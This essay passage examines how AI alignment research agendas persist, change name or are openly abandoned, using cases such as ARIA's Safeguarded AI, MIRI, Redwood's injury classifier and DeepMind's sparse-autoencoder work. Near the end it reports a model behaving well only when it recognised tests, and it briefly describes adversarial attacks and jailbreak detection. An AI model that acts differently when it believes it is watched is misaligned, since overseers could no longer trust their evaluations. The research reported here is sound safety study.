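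When Zollman gave everyone in his model very strong opinions, groups that shared all their results became the most reliable. Groups with both strong opinions and few connections did badly, and many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. The benefit comes from what he calls transient diversity, meaning that people explore different methods for long enough to judge them fairly, then converge. Either strong opinions or few connections can produce this diversity, but together they make the disagreement last too long.

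Alignment researchers who post on a public forum share their results widely, so some stubbornness among them could be useful. Stubbornness is more likely to be harmful in an agenda that only a few specialists follow, especially if its founder and staff read mostly each other's work.

Unlike Chamberlin's doting parents, Zollman's stubborn researchers count every result at its full value, and they are slow to change their minds only because they started with strong opinions. In later simulations of the same kind, researchers with a moderate bias towards their own view still helped the group, but those with a strong bias ignored the theories they disliked, and the group could split into camps. There are also ways to keep several ideas alive without stubbornness. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, people who copy a randomly chosen method that is better than their own can outperform people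 who always copy the best one. Zollman (2025), surveying research on how people's connections shape their beliefs, calls the relationship quite complex, though he thinks it offers a few general lessons. A field would be unwise to use a simulation to decide how dogmatic its researchers should be.

All these models assume that evidence keeps coming and that people can recognise it. In Kitcher's molecule story, everyone can tell whether a proposed structure is right. When he extends the model to rival theories, he assumes that only a correct theory overcomes all its problems, but admits that in reality ingenious people might keep a false one looking plausible. The researchers in Zollman's model get 1,000 honest trials in every round. Brandt may get at most one debatable result every few years. She could persist her whole career without learning enough to change her mind, and the models give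 no reason to think that her persistence would help.

### Working on an idea without believing it

The models require only that some people keep working on unpopular methods, and those people may not need to believe in them. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was solving problems quickly, even if an older one had more evidence behind it. Brandt could pursue ledger training on those terms and tell everyone how much confidence she still had in it.

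Kitcher doubts that the distinction solves the problem by itself. If a scientist's only aim is to hold true beliefs, working on the less likely theory seems a poor way to get them. That work starts to make sense when she sees herself as part of a community that wants several ideas explored.

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an attitude that lets a researcher argue for a theory without believing it. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous, and she agrees that this is more likely. But few people are investigating whether the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes up that theory, argues for it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

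Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. Within a particular field, someone who endorses a claim is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans research around it. They stay committed despite considerable contrary evidence, unless they know the claim is false, and they aim to help the inquiry as a whole. People shouldn't believe a claim they consider more likely false than true, but Fleisher thinks they may endorse it. He argues that such people benefit research because objections are sometimes mistaken, and because someone has to develop the best version of a theory before others can judge it.

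Only some benefits count as proper reasons for endorsing a theory. Suppose Ellie thinks better after a good lunch, and the signalling laboratory is next to a good sandwich shop. Working there might help her find the truth, but no biologist would accept the sandwiches as a reason to defend the theory. Fleisher argues that each field has standards for which reasons count, and that these standards allow scientists to cite how research effort is divided but not the quality of their lunch. By the same test, Brandt's public association with ledger training and the invitations it brings her would not be good reasons for her to keep endorsing it.

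*The Mix Matters* uses a similar distinction in a simulation like Zollman's, with separate rules for what people should believe and what they should investigate. It argues that moving towards colleagues' opinions conflicts with successful research because of how these rules combine.

One objection is that Ellie misleads her readers. Fleisher responds in *A Defense of Endorsement* that endorsement can be perfectly sincere because it is not deceptive. This is plausible among specialists, who know that a bold paper may be arguing for a hypothesis. But someone at an AI company who has to decide whether to rely on ledgers may not know this when they read that ledgers expose hidden goals.

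Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright go further in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (2021). They use the physicist William H. Bragg's early work to show that successful science has broken rules philosophers propose for ordinary assertions, such as saying only what one believes. They argue that science needs this freedom in the long run because the community, not just the author, has to sort good ideas from bad. If they are right, an author who drops a published claim hasn't necessarily broken a promise about what they believed. But the sorting depends on colleagues testing the claim, and many alignment agendas have few people who do this.

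A more practical difficulty is that people rarely work hard on ideas they doubt. Several of Mitroff's scientists said this, and Chamberlin warned that a working hypothesis can easily turn into a ruling theory. In the essay-writing experiment in 39 laboratories, arguing for a position seemed to change what people thought of it, which gives some reason to think Chamberlin was right. After defending the signalling theory for ten years, Ellie may well believe it, whatever the evidence.

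Money and recognition could make up for some of the missing conviction. Kitcher's prize seekers knowingly switch to the less promising method because fewer people will share the credit. A funder could offer Brandt a two-year grant to give ledger training its best chance, with the same pay whether it works or not. She would then have less need to persuade herself that it would succeed.

### Old scientists and dead ones

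The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this idea in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by examining how British scientists of different ages responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. Scientists who still rejected evolution ten years after *On the Origin of Species* were older on average than those who had accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the theory.

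Age is a poor measure of attachment, however, because an elderly botanist might never have published a view on where species come from, while a young one might have just built a reputation on the opposite theory. A better test would compare scientists who had defended the old view in print with others of the same age who had not.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the specialisms of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with similar specialisms whose leading scientist was alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many were by newcomers to the area.

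Since the timing of such deaths has little to do with how well a theory is doing, this is fairly good evidence that a star's presence keeps some people out of a field. It is not evidence that the stars were wrong or refused to admit mistakes. Few of them could have blocked rivals through journals or grant committees, so many outsiders had probably just been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. The newcomers also came from other areas, which may have lost some good papers as a result.

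Neither Kitcher's model nor Zollman's includes this harm, because nobody in them avoids a method out of respect for its champion. A founder could cause it in a field without being stubborn. If it occurs in alignment research, the years Brandt spends on ledger training may matter less than the work lost when people with a different idea about how to expose a model's reasons think of the subject as hers and work on something else.

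## Agendas that change name or aim without a statement of failure

The founder of a named agenda can quietly rename the work or stop mentioning it, instead of defending it for ever or announcing that it failed. The third premise of the argument about named agendas is that founders delay or disguise a concession because of what they would personally lose by making it. Anyone testing this on real cases must first distinguish a disguised failure from an ordinary change of plan.

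### Five outcomes and a test

Suppose Nadia Brandt returns to ledger training a year after its failed test. She could do any of the following.

| Outcome | What Brandt does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refinement | Keeps the claim that ledgers expose hidden goals, and changes how often the model writes in them |
| Wider scope | Says that ledger training is about making AI systems easier to audit, with hidden goals as one use among several |
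| New label | Calls the work "structured disclosure" |
| Silence | Stops posting about it and takes up another subject |
| Open concession | Writes that the ledgers didn't expose hidden goals and that she no longer expects them to |

She could also combine several of these, for example by widening the scope and changing the label in the same post. A wider scope is particularly hard to judge because researchers often find that a method has more uses than they first thought, but a broader aim also makes the original claim a smaller part of the agenda, so fewer people notice if that claim fails.

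A reader can list the claims in the oldest full statement of the agenda before looking at any later version, then mark each claim as kept, weakened or missing in the newest one. For each weakened or missing claim, the reader can look for a public explanation from someone responsible for the work. If all the important claims are still there, the author has refined the agenda or just relabelled it. If some have gone without explanation, the author has quietly renamed the work or fallen silent. An author who explains the loss may be conceding that a claim was wrong, but may also have dropped it for another reason, such as somebody else having already done the work.

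The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a related test in 1970. He described a research programme as a hard core of central claims, surrounded by assumptions that scientists adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate what people already know. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme but should not deny its poor record. By his standard, Brandt could explain every retreat candidly and still have a degenerating agenda, or make progress after quietly dropping a bad early claim.

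### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published a plan called the Open Agency Architecture in 2022. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* summarises it as using AI systems of nearly human ability to build a detailed simulation of the world, then training an AI system in the simulation and proving mathematically that the system avoids catastrophe. Dalrymple later worked on a version of the plan at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

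Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, objected that developers mostly check a model by trying many inputs and looking for bad outputs. If they find none, they have learned little about the inputs they didn't try. He wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition C in a set I:

for all C in I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

The guarantee would come from a "gatekeeper". For example, experts and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of a power grid and a definition of harm. Developers would train an AI controller, and another AI system would search for a proof that the controller kept the risk of harm below a set limit. A simple, trusted program would then check the proof, and the operators would use the controller only if the proof was valid. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the controller had to have less than a 1 in 10,000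 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a sceptic. The first was to build the modelling language and proof checker, to show that people can define safety precisely enough. The second was for a machine learning team in a secure institution to train controllers that came with proofs and still outperformed ordinary ones. The third was to get an organisation to use such a system in practice.

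Dalrymple's greatest hope was for a worldwide scientific consensus. He argued that rival developers and governments could have good reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, if the method took less than 15 years to protect humanity from rogue AI and meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Under his assumptions, none of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

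### How the plan changed

On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had dropped the second phase of the Safeguarded AI programme's machine learning strand. It said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged", but that the pace of AI progress had "fundamentally altered our path".

Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected no team for the second phase. Yet it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the selection so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" His account suggests that administrative routine kept the strand going in its last weeks, and that this question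 was enough to end it.

In a later update to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application. It wrote that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The main text of the 2024 thesis did not state this hypothesis explicitly, although an agreement to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers plainly depended on something like it.

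Dalrymple then moved from director to technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she reported that the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. She also wrote that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

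The claims test gives the following result.

| Claim in 2024 | Position in May 2026 | Reason ARIA gave |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI can write precise, checkable models of real systems and their safety | Kept, and extended to software, hardware and more of science | A broader toolkit will be more useful as AI improves |
| A dedicated team can train competitive controllers that come with proofs | Strand cancelled | AI companies will probably supply the abilities |
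| A gatekeeper can make AI safe to use in a critical physical system | Postponed, with cybersecurity first | Cybersecurity is more urgent |
| The world can agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Judged less likely | None in the thesis |

The gap in the last row matters because it concerns the most ambitious claim, international consensus. Ammann refers readers to the November 2025 announcement for a discussion of the changes, but the announcement doesn't mention consensus. Dalrymple gave the missing explanation on a podcast.

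### Dalrymple's own account

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview recorded after he stepped down as director, Dalrymple says that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 rested on the premise that researchers would find a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would make everyone with enough computing power adopt it or an equivalent. He no longer thinks that is politically feasible. He cites a late 2025 Reuters report about China's crash programme to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. If China's leaders expect the programme to succeed, they have less reason to accept a slowdown.

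He still thinks the method could work technically. He estimates that tasks precise enough for a boxed superintelligence to solve safely make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. This measure differs from the 5 per cent in his thesis, but it suggests that he gave up on the politics rather than the economics. He also concedes that the work is late. In 2022 he predicted that it would take five to ten years, which others thought absurdly fast, but he now says it would have to be ready already to prevent the first dangerous superintelligence. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be aligned, and hopes that the aligned ones will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate.

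His optimism about aligned AI was recent. In January 2026, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Taking the middle of each range, the change in odds is

(0.45 / 0.55) / (0.065 / 0.935) ≈ 12,

so his new evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't.

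In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a discussion with Alfour, David "davidad" Dalrymple describes how his views changed. From 1999 to 2012 he believed that an AI system with superhuman abilities in every field would also be superhumanly moral. From 2016 to 2023 he thought a system could have those abilities without being moral, because AlphaZero had mastered board games without learning anything from people. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to make a capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good. He says this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

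He says that talking to language models over the past year restored his confidence, and admits that his 2024 self would have found this very suspicious. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither people nor models have discovered what goodness is, that models regularly try to deceive him, and that long conversations with a model change the user's judgement in ways nobody can guard against. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* called the dialogue "quite strange and under-discussed". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

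Dalrymple's new view is partly a return to an old one. In another LessWrong dialogue, with tutor vals, Dalrymple (davidad) recalls that some of his first comments on the site, 14 years earlier, said he wasn't worried about AI because minds naturally tend towards certain values. He later officially retracted those comments, and says he is now tempted to unretract them. Attachment might draw a researcher back to a view they held when they were young, though people who worry about attachment usually think of researchers who can't leave their current agenda. Dalrymple's history is compatible with that kind of return, and equally with his having been right the first time.

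According to the podcast, Dalrymple announced his next agenda, Alignment with Awakening, on 1 April 2026. In the interview he also calls it "bodhitropic alignment", among other names, and describes these names as gestures towards an idea rather than technical terms. The idea is that some moral claims are truer than others, and that wisdom is the ability to tell which. Dalrymple thinks that the world's wisdom traditions agree on a good deal at their deepest level, and that AI systems can learn from what they share. Like Turner with shard theory, he had a new named agenda to move to.

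### Reframing or open change?

A critic could fairly say that some of ARIA's language reframes the programme. In 2024 Dalrymple wrote that the programme's goal was to show that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many uses of AI, and the toolkit was one of three parts. When ARIA announced Ammann's appointment, it described the core mission as building the toolkit and said that this "remains the same". On an earlier programme page, ARIA promised a gatekeeper and the kind of guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's current goal still includes quantitative guarantees, but for what AI agents produce, and it leaves out the gatekeeper. Someone who read only these summaries would underestimate the change.

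ARIA's reasons also all came from outside the programme: AI companies moved faster than expected, and dangerous models became easier to get. Such reasons do little harm to a programme, because they don't suggest that anyone reasoned badly in 2024. ARIA's cancellation of the strand and the funding call also removed the most direct tests of the second and third claims, so Dalrymple, unlike Brandt, has no failed experiment to explain.

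But an outside reason for changing an agenda may be true. If AI companies are about to release models that can do the job, spending £18 million to develop the same abilities would be a waste, even if the original plan was good. ARIA put the word "pivot" in its headline and admitted that a hypothesis had been false. Ammann gave the sum of money, linked to the old thesis, and added an appendix explaining that "TA2", which used to mean machine learning, now means applications. They made the changes easy to trace, so they were probably not trying to hide them.

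The delay was also short, with about five months between the Reuters report and Ammann's statement that consensus had become less likely. Dalrymple may have had doubts before the report, but nothing he says suggests that he kept them to himself for years.

This is better described as an openly explained change, though reassuring opening phrases make it sound smaller than it was. Dalrymple went further on international coordination, conceding that his premise no longer held. He was most explicit after leaving the director's job, which fits the idea that responsibility for a programme makes people more guarded. Ammann, who had to keep the programme credible, mentioned the same change in a single sentence. But as a new director she could revise the plan without disowning a thesis she had published herself, so a change of leadership may make candour easier.

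### MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI

The claims test works only if a reader can find out what the original claims were. Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), argues that around 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to build a "Friendly AI" itself, meaning a very powerful, world-altering system with good values. Dai thinks people could have seen at the time that this was a bad plan, partly because a small team could never have been sure enough that it had found every hidden problem to justify switching the system on.

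Commenters disagreed about whether that had been MIRI's plan. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered them aiming instead to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Another recalled that MIRI had deliberately changed its aim in about 2016, though he wasn't confident of the date. It had first aimed to design an AI system that would act on humanity's ideal wishes, and then a more limited one that people could correct, which would stabilise the world while they worked on the rest. Others cited documents from 2001 and a video posted in 2011 as evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky had intended to build Friendly AI.

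Dai reworded his description of the plan after discussing it with two other users, removing a phrase about taking over the world. He said that what everyone on LessWrong knew 12 years earlier "now requires hard-to-find evidence to establish". He remembers no clear retraction until much later, and couldn't find one. The commenter who remembered the three other aims reread some of the old discussions and accepted that building Friendly AI directly had been a real strategic option at the time.

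If the switch happened as described, MIRI changed its aim on purpose, and people who worked there knew. Articles about the more limited kind of AI system were public, but readers can't infer from an article about a new aim that the old one has been dropped. MIRI also kept most of its research confidential for several years, which makes it harder for outsiders to date the change. MIRI need not have been protecting its reputation. An organisation that regards its plans as provisional may see no need to retract one, and Yudkowsky had openly allowed that other strategies might prove better.

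### Old ideas without their old names

In 2026 a forum user asked which alignment ideas people had more or less abandoned and suggested six, including impact measures, the family of methods that includes Turner's attainable utility preservation. Turner had said publicly that his method was pointless for aligning advanced AI, but commenters argued in several replies that other ideas on the list were still alive.

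One reply concerned quantilisers, a proposal for AI systems that don't try too hard. A quantiliser starts with a source of ordinary actions, such as things people might do, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the best 1 per cent, say. The commenter argued that AI companies now do something very similar by accident. When they train a language model to earn rewards, they often subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

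reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL measures how far, on average, the new model's outputs have moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty. According to the commenter, companies added the penalty because the outputs otherwise became incoherent, and seldom out of concern for alignment.

The claims test shows what has been lost. A quantiliser that picks from the best 1 per cent can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original source. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, the quantiliser will choose a disaster at most once in 10,000 times. The penalty limits only average drift. A model that raised the chance of disaster from one in a million to one in ten could have a KL of

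0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.06,

compared with ln(100) ≈ 4.6 for the quantiliser. It would have drifted less on average and still be 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as the quantiliser's upper limit. The aim of restrained optimisation survives under another name, but the guarantee doesn't. No founder was protecting a reputation here, since the engineers were solving a different problem.

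Another commenter thought microscope AI was also alive. Microscope AI means studying what a trained model has learned by examining its internals, instead of letting it act in the world. As evidence, he cited language models that write code and mathematical proofs. This stretches the idea a long way, because a model that writes a program is producing outputs, which microscope AI was supposed to make unnecessary. People who like an idea can keep calling it alive by widening its definition, whether or not they invented it.

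A whole field can also change its name without dropping any claims. People worried that AI could cause human extinction used to call their subject "AI safety". When others began to use the phrase for problems such as biased algorithms and misinformation, many of the original group switched to "AI alignment" to avoid confusion. Then people began to use that term more broadly too, and Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few adopted. The group still held the same beliefs, so a new name is weak evidence that anything has failed.

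### Why silence is hard to count

When an author goes silent about an agenda, no document records when or why. After two years without a post, the author may have lost faith in the agenda, run out of money or joined a company that restricts publication, or may be halfway through a long proof. Some ideas that people call abandoned were never agendas. Market making, one of the six on the forum list, had appeared in only one post, according to the person who listed it.

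A search for concessions will also miss some. Institutions' statements, such as MIRI's in 2020 or DeepMind's about its interpretability work, are easy to find, while a student's may be in a comment that nobody linked to. Two people searching independently could estimate how many they had missed. Suppose they check 40 inactive agendas, and one finds 12 concessions, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 16, but the estimated total is

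12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two searchers would have classed 24 authors as silent, when the true number was probably nearer 20. Even 20 may be too high, because the formula assumes that one searcher's chance of finding a concession doesn't depend on whether the other found it, and a remark buried in an old comment thread is hard for both to find. Asking the authors directly would uncover more concessions, although those who kept quiet to protect their reputations may not want to answer.

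## Agendas whose authors said they had fallen short

Some alignment teams have said plainly that their work failed, as MIRI did in 2020, Redwood Research in 2022 and Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025. All three conceded less than some readers assumed and had fairly secure funding at the time.

### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI began new research projects and kept most of the details private. It hoped to find a foundation for powerful AI that people could understand well enough to align. Developers instead make nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little until a system performs well. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, so nobody fully understands it. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

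A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Nate Soares, then its executive director, that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had done the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and he thought other people might build artificial general intelligence before it produced useful results.

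No failed experiment forced Soares to say this. Outsiders couldn't see the research, so they couldn't have shown that it was going badly. In the worked example with skilled and less skilled researchers, an author in that position did better by keeping quiet. But MIRI reported to its donors every year, and they would eventually have asked what the projects had produced.

When MIRI summarised the update on LessWrong, it put Soares's verdict first. It also said that it was well funded and wouldn't hold a fundraiser that winter. It had received about $6.4 million during the year, mostly from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. It had no new agenda to replace the old one, and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. An organisation that had to raise the next year's salaries that winter would have found it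 much harder to publish such a summary.

Soares and many of his colleagues at MIRI still had some hope in the theory and thought somebody might rescue the projects. They also remained pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals, so they could admit that their own work had fallen short without conceding that their rivals had been right. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them, while others tried to rescue the old projects or explored new ones.

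Although MIRI's announcement was frank, some readers thought it had abandoned more than it had. In a forum discussion, one wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an agent reasons and makes decisions. A MIRI employee replied that it was scaling back only the projects it had started in 2017, and that its agent foundations work continued. The reader explained that by "agent foundations" he had meant any research into the fundamentals of agency, which would include the failed projects, while the employee meant the particular problems in MIRI's published agendas. Using one name for both was another case of the jingle fallacy.

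In 2023 MIRI made a larger change, which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described in a 2024 strategy update. MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. It would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon quoted Soares's 2020 verdict and gave two newer reasons: MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected.

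Bourgon also described earlier reversals. When Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, they wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. Bourgon cited Paul Graham's advice to keep your identity small, and said that if a stereotypical MIRI belief turned out to be wrong, MIRI should drop it. His history leaves out the plan to build Friendly AI that Wei Dai remembers, so MIRI has been more open about some of its changes than others.

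Several people praised MIRI's humility. One critic expected it to gain little political influence and to succeed only in discouraging technical research. MIRI also published an internal dissent arguing that research was still the organization's greater strength.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, had ten staff in October 2021. Its first big project used adversarial training, in which people repeatedly search for inputs that make a model fail and developers train the model on those failures. The team hoped this could eventually stop advanced AI systems from doing something catastrophic in rare situations that ordinary tests miss.

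Redwood Research used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. Its system would read three sentences of a story and write a fourth in which nobody got hurt. The team trained a classifier to predict whether a person would say a sentence involved an injury, so that the system could keep generating sentences until one passed. They wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through.

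The team published its results on 5 May 2022. About 2.5 per cent of the original text contained injuries. With a strict threshold, even the first version of the classifier let very few injuries through, so adversarial training could do little to lower the rate on ordinary stories.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failures on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
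| Time for a person with special tools to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The team tested ordinary stories on 100,000 examples. At those rates one would expect about three failures before training and two after, which is much too small a difference to mean anything. The second row matters more, because the project was about deliberate attempts to break the system. A reader pointed out in the comments that the effort had only doubled, when he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. If every further round of training doubled the time again, the number of rounds needed before a failure took a working year (2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes) to find would be

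log₂(120,000 / 26) ≈ 12.

Someone from the team replied that they had also hoped for more, but that the classifier was still quite robust compared with ordinary models.

Daniel Ziegler, a member of the team, gave a gloomier account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* on 17 September. He wrote that the team had fallen "well short" of its target. Since publishing the paper, it had found that its classifiers had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50 per cent, the classifier marked more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of these examples as injury-free, although people had labelled 79 per cent of those in the training set as injurious.

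One of Ziegler's colleagues also spent about 40 minutes using the team's tools to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of involving an injury. The one encouraging result of the follow-up work was that the tools made contractors about twice as fast at finding mild failures.

Redwood Research said it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. In a notice added at the top of the May post, it called the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and linked to the new post.

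Ziegler blamed much of the failure on how the team had run the project. It had asked contractors to make the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote ambiguous cases instead of shocking ones. It had updated the model only once while the contractors were using the final version of the tools. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. And it could fail just by misunderstanding a scene. A larger model might have fixed that problem without researchers learning much about alignment.

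For these reasons, Ziegler didn't think the team had shown that adversarial training fails. The team was still excited about the method and moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. He may have been right, but any team that wants to continue would find this explanation convenient. Redwood kept the agenda after conceding that a project had fallen short and that it had oversold the results. Nadia Brandt would be in a similar position if she admitted that her test of ledger training had gone badly and proposed a better version.

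The admission doesn't seem to have hurt Redwood's standing on LessWrong. The two posts received almost the same score, 142 for the first and 143 for the second. In a later review of 2022 posts, one user said the update had made him hopeful that people who overstate things can say "oops" and move on. But in a 2023 discussion of Redwood's record, a commenter who liked the choice of problem thought the team should have realised much sooner that its approach was unlikely to work.

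Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, probably wasn't surprised by the announcement. Its co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, was on Redwood's board, and Ziegler thanked him for detailed feedback on the post. A researcher whose funder knows only their published successes would have more reason to worry about making such an announcement.

### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

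Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained model produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 1,000 neurons there would be 499,500 such pairs, and real models can also use larger combinations.

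A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to separate these concepts. It turns the model's activations, a list of numbers x, into a much longer list f that consists almost entirely of zeros. It then uses f to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original list. In one common version, researchers train it to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second discourages the network from using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each entry, or latent, would stand for one concept. Some early latents looked very clear, including one in a tiny model that seemed to mean "God". But closer inspection showed that such a latent might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection.

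In April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. At first it measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations using few latents. The team could improve this measure, but didn't know how good it had to be for autoencoders to help with safety.

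The team then tested autoencoders on the practical problem of detecting users who wanted something harmful, even when the users had added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to comply anyway. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. For comparison they used linear probes, an old method that takes a weighted sum of all the activations and needs little compute. They had expected detectors based on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because such detectors would have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns.

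Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector based on a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

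Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. One latent responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, and acknowledge that the correction slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

The DeepMind team called its results disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had reached similar conclusions on different tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent advantages. That paper wasn't entirely independent confirmation, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies. *Takeaways From Our Recent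 Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as the 2025 paper, described their results as "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier.

About 11 months after announcing its goals, the DeepMind team said it would deprioritize fundamental autoencoder research. It speculated that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders, but expected them to remain useful for some tasks. The researchers had a clear way to find out they were wrong when they tested their prediction about unfamiliar prompts, but not when they relied on reconstruction scores.

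### From one technique to the whole ambition

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had once thought researchers might come to understand everything important that happens inside a model, but that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he argued against giving up on the field.

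On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now chose problems that seemed important for safety, measuring its progress on tasks it could test on current models. The team said it had been disappointed with the progress that it and others had made towards full reverse-engineering. It also admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its autoencoder research.

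One of its main examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in the company's existing tests for misalignment, apparently because it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders, which had taken years of work, did no better than this simple subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

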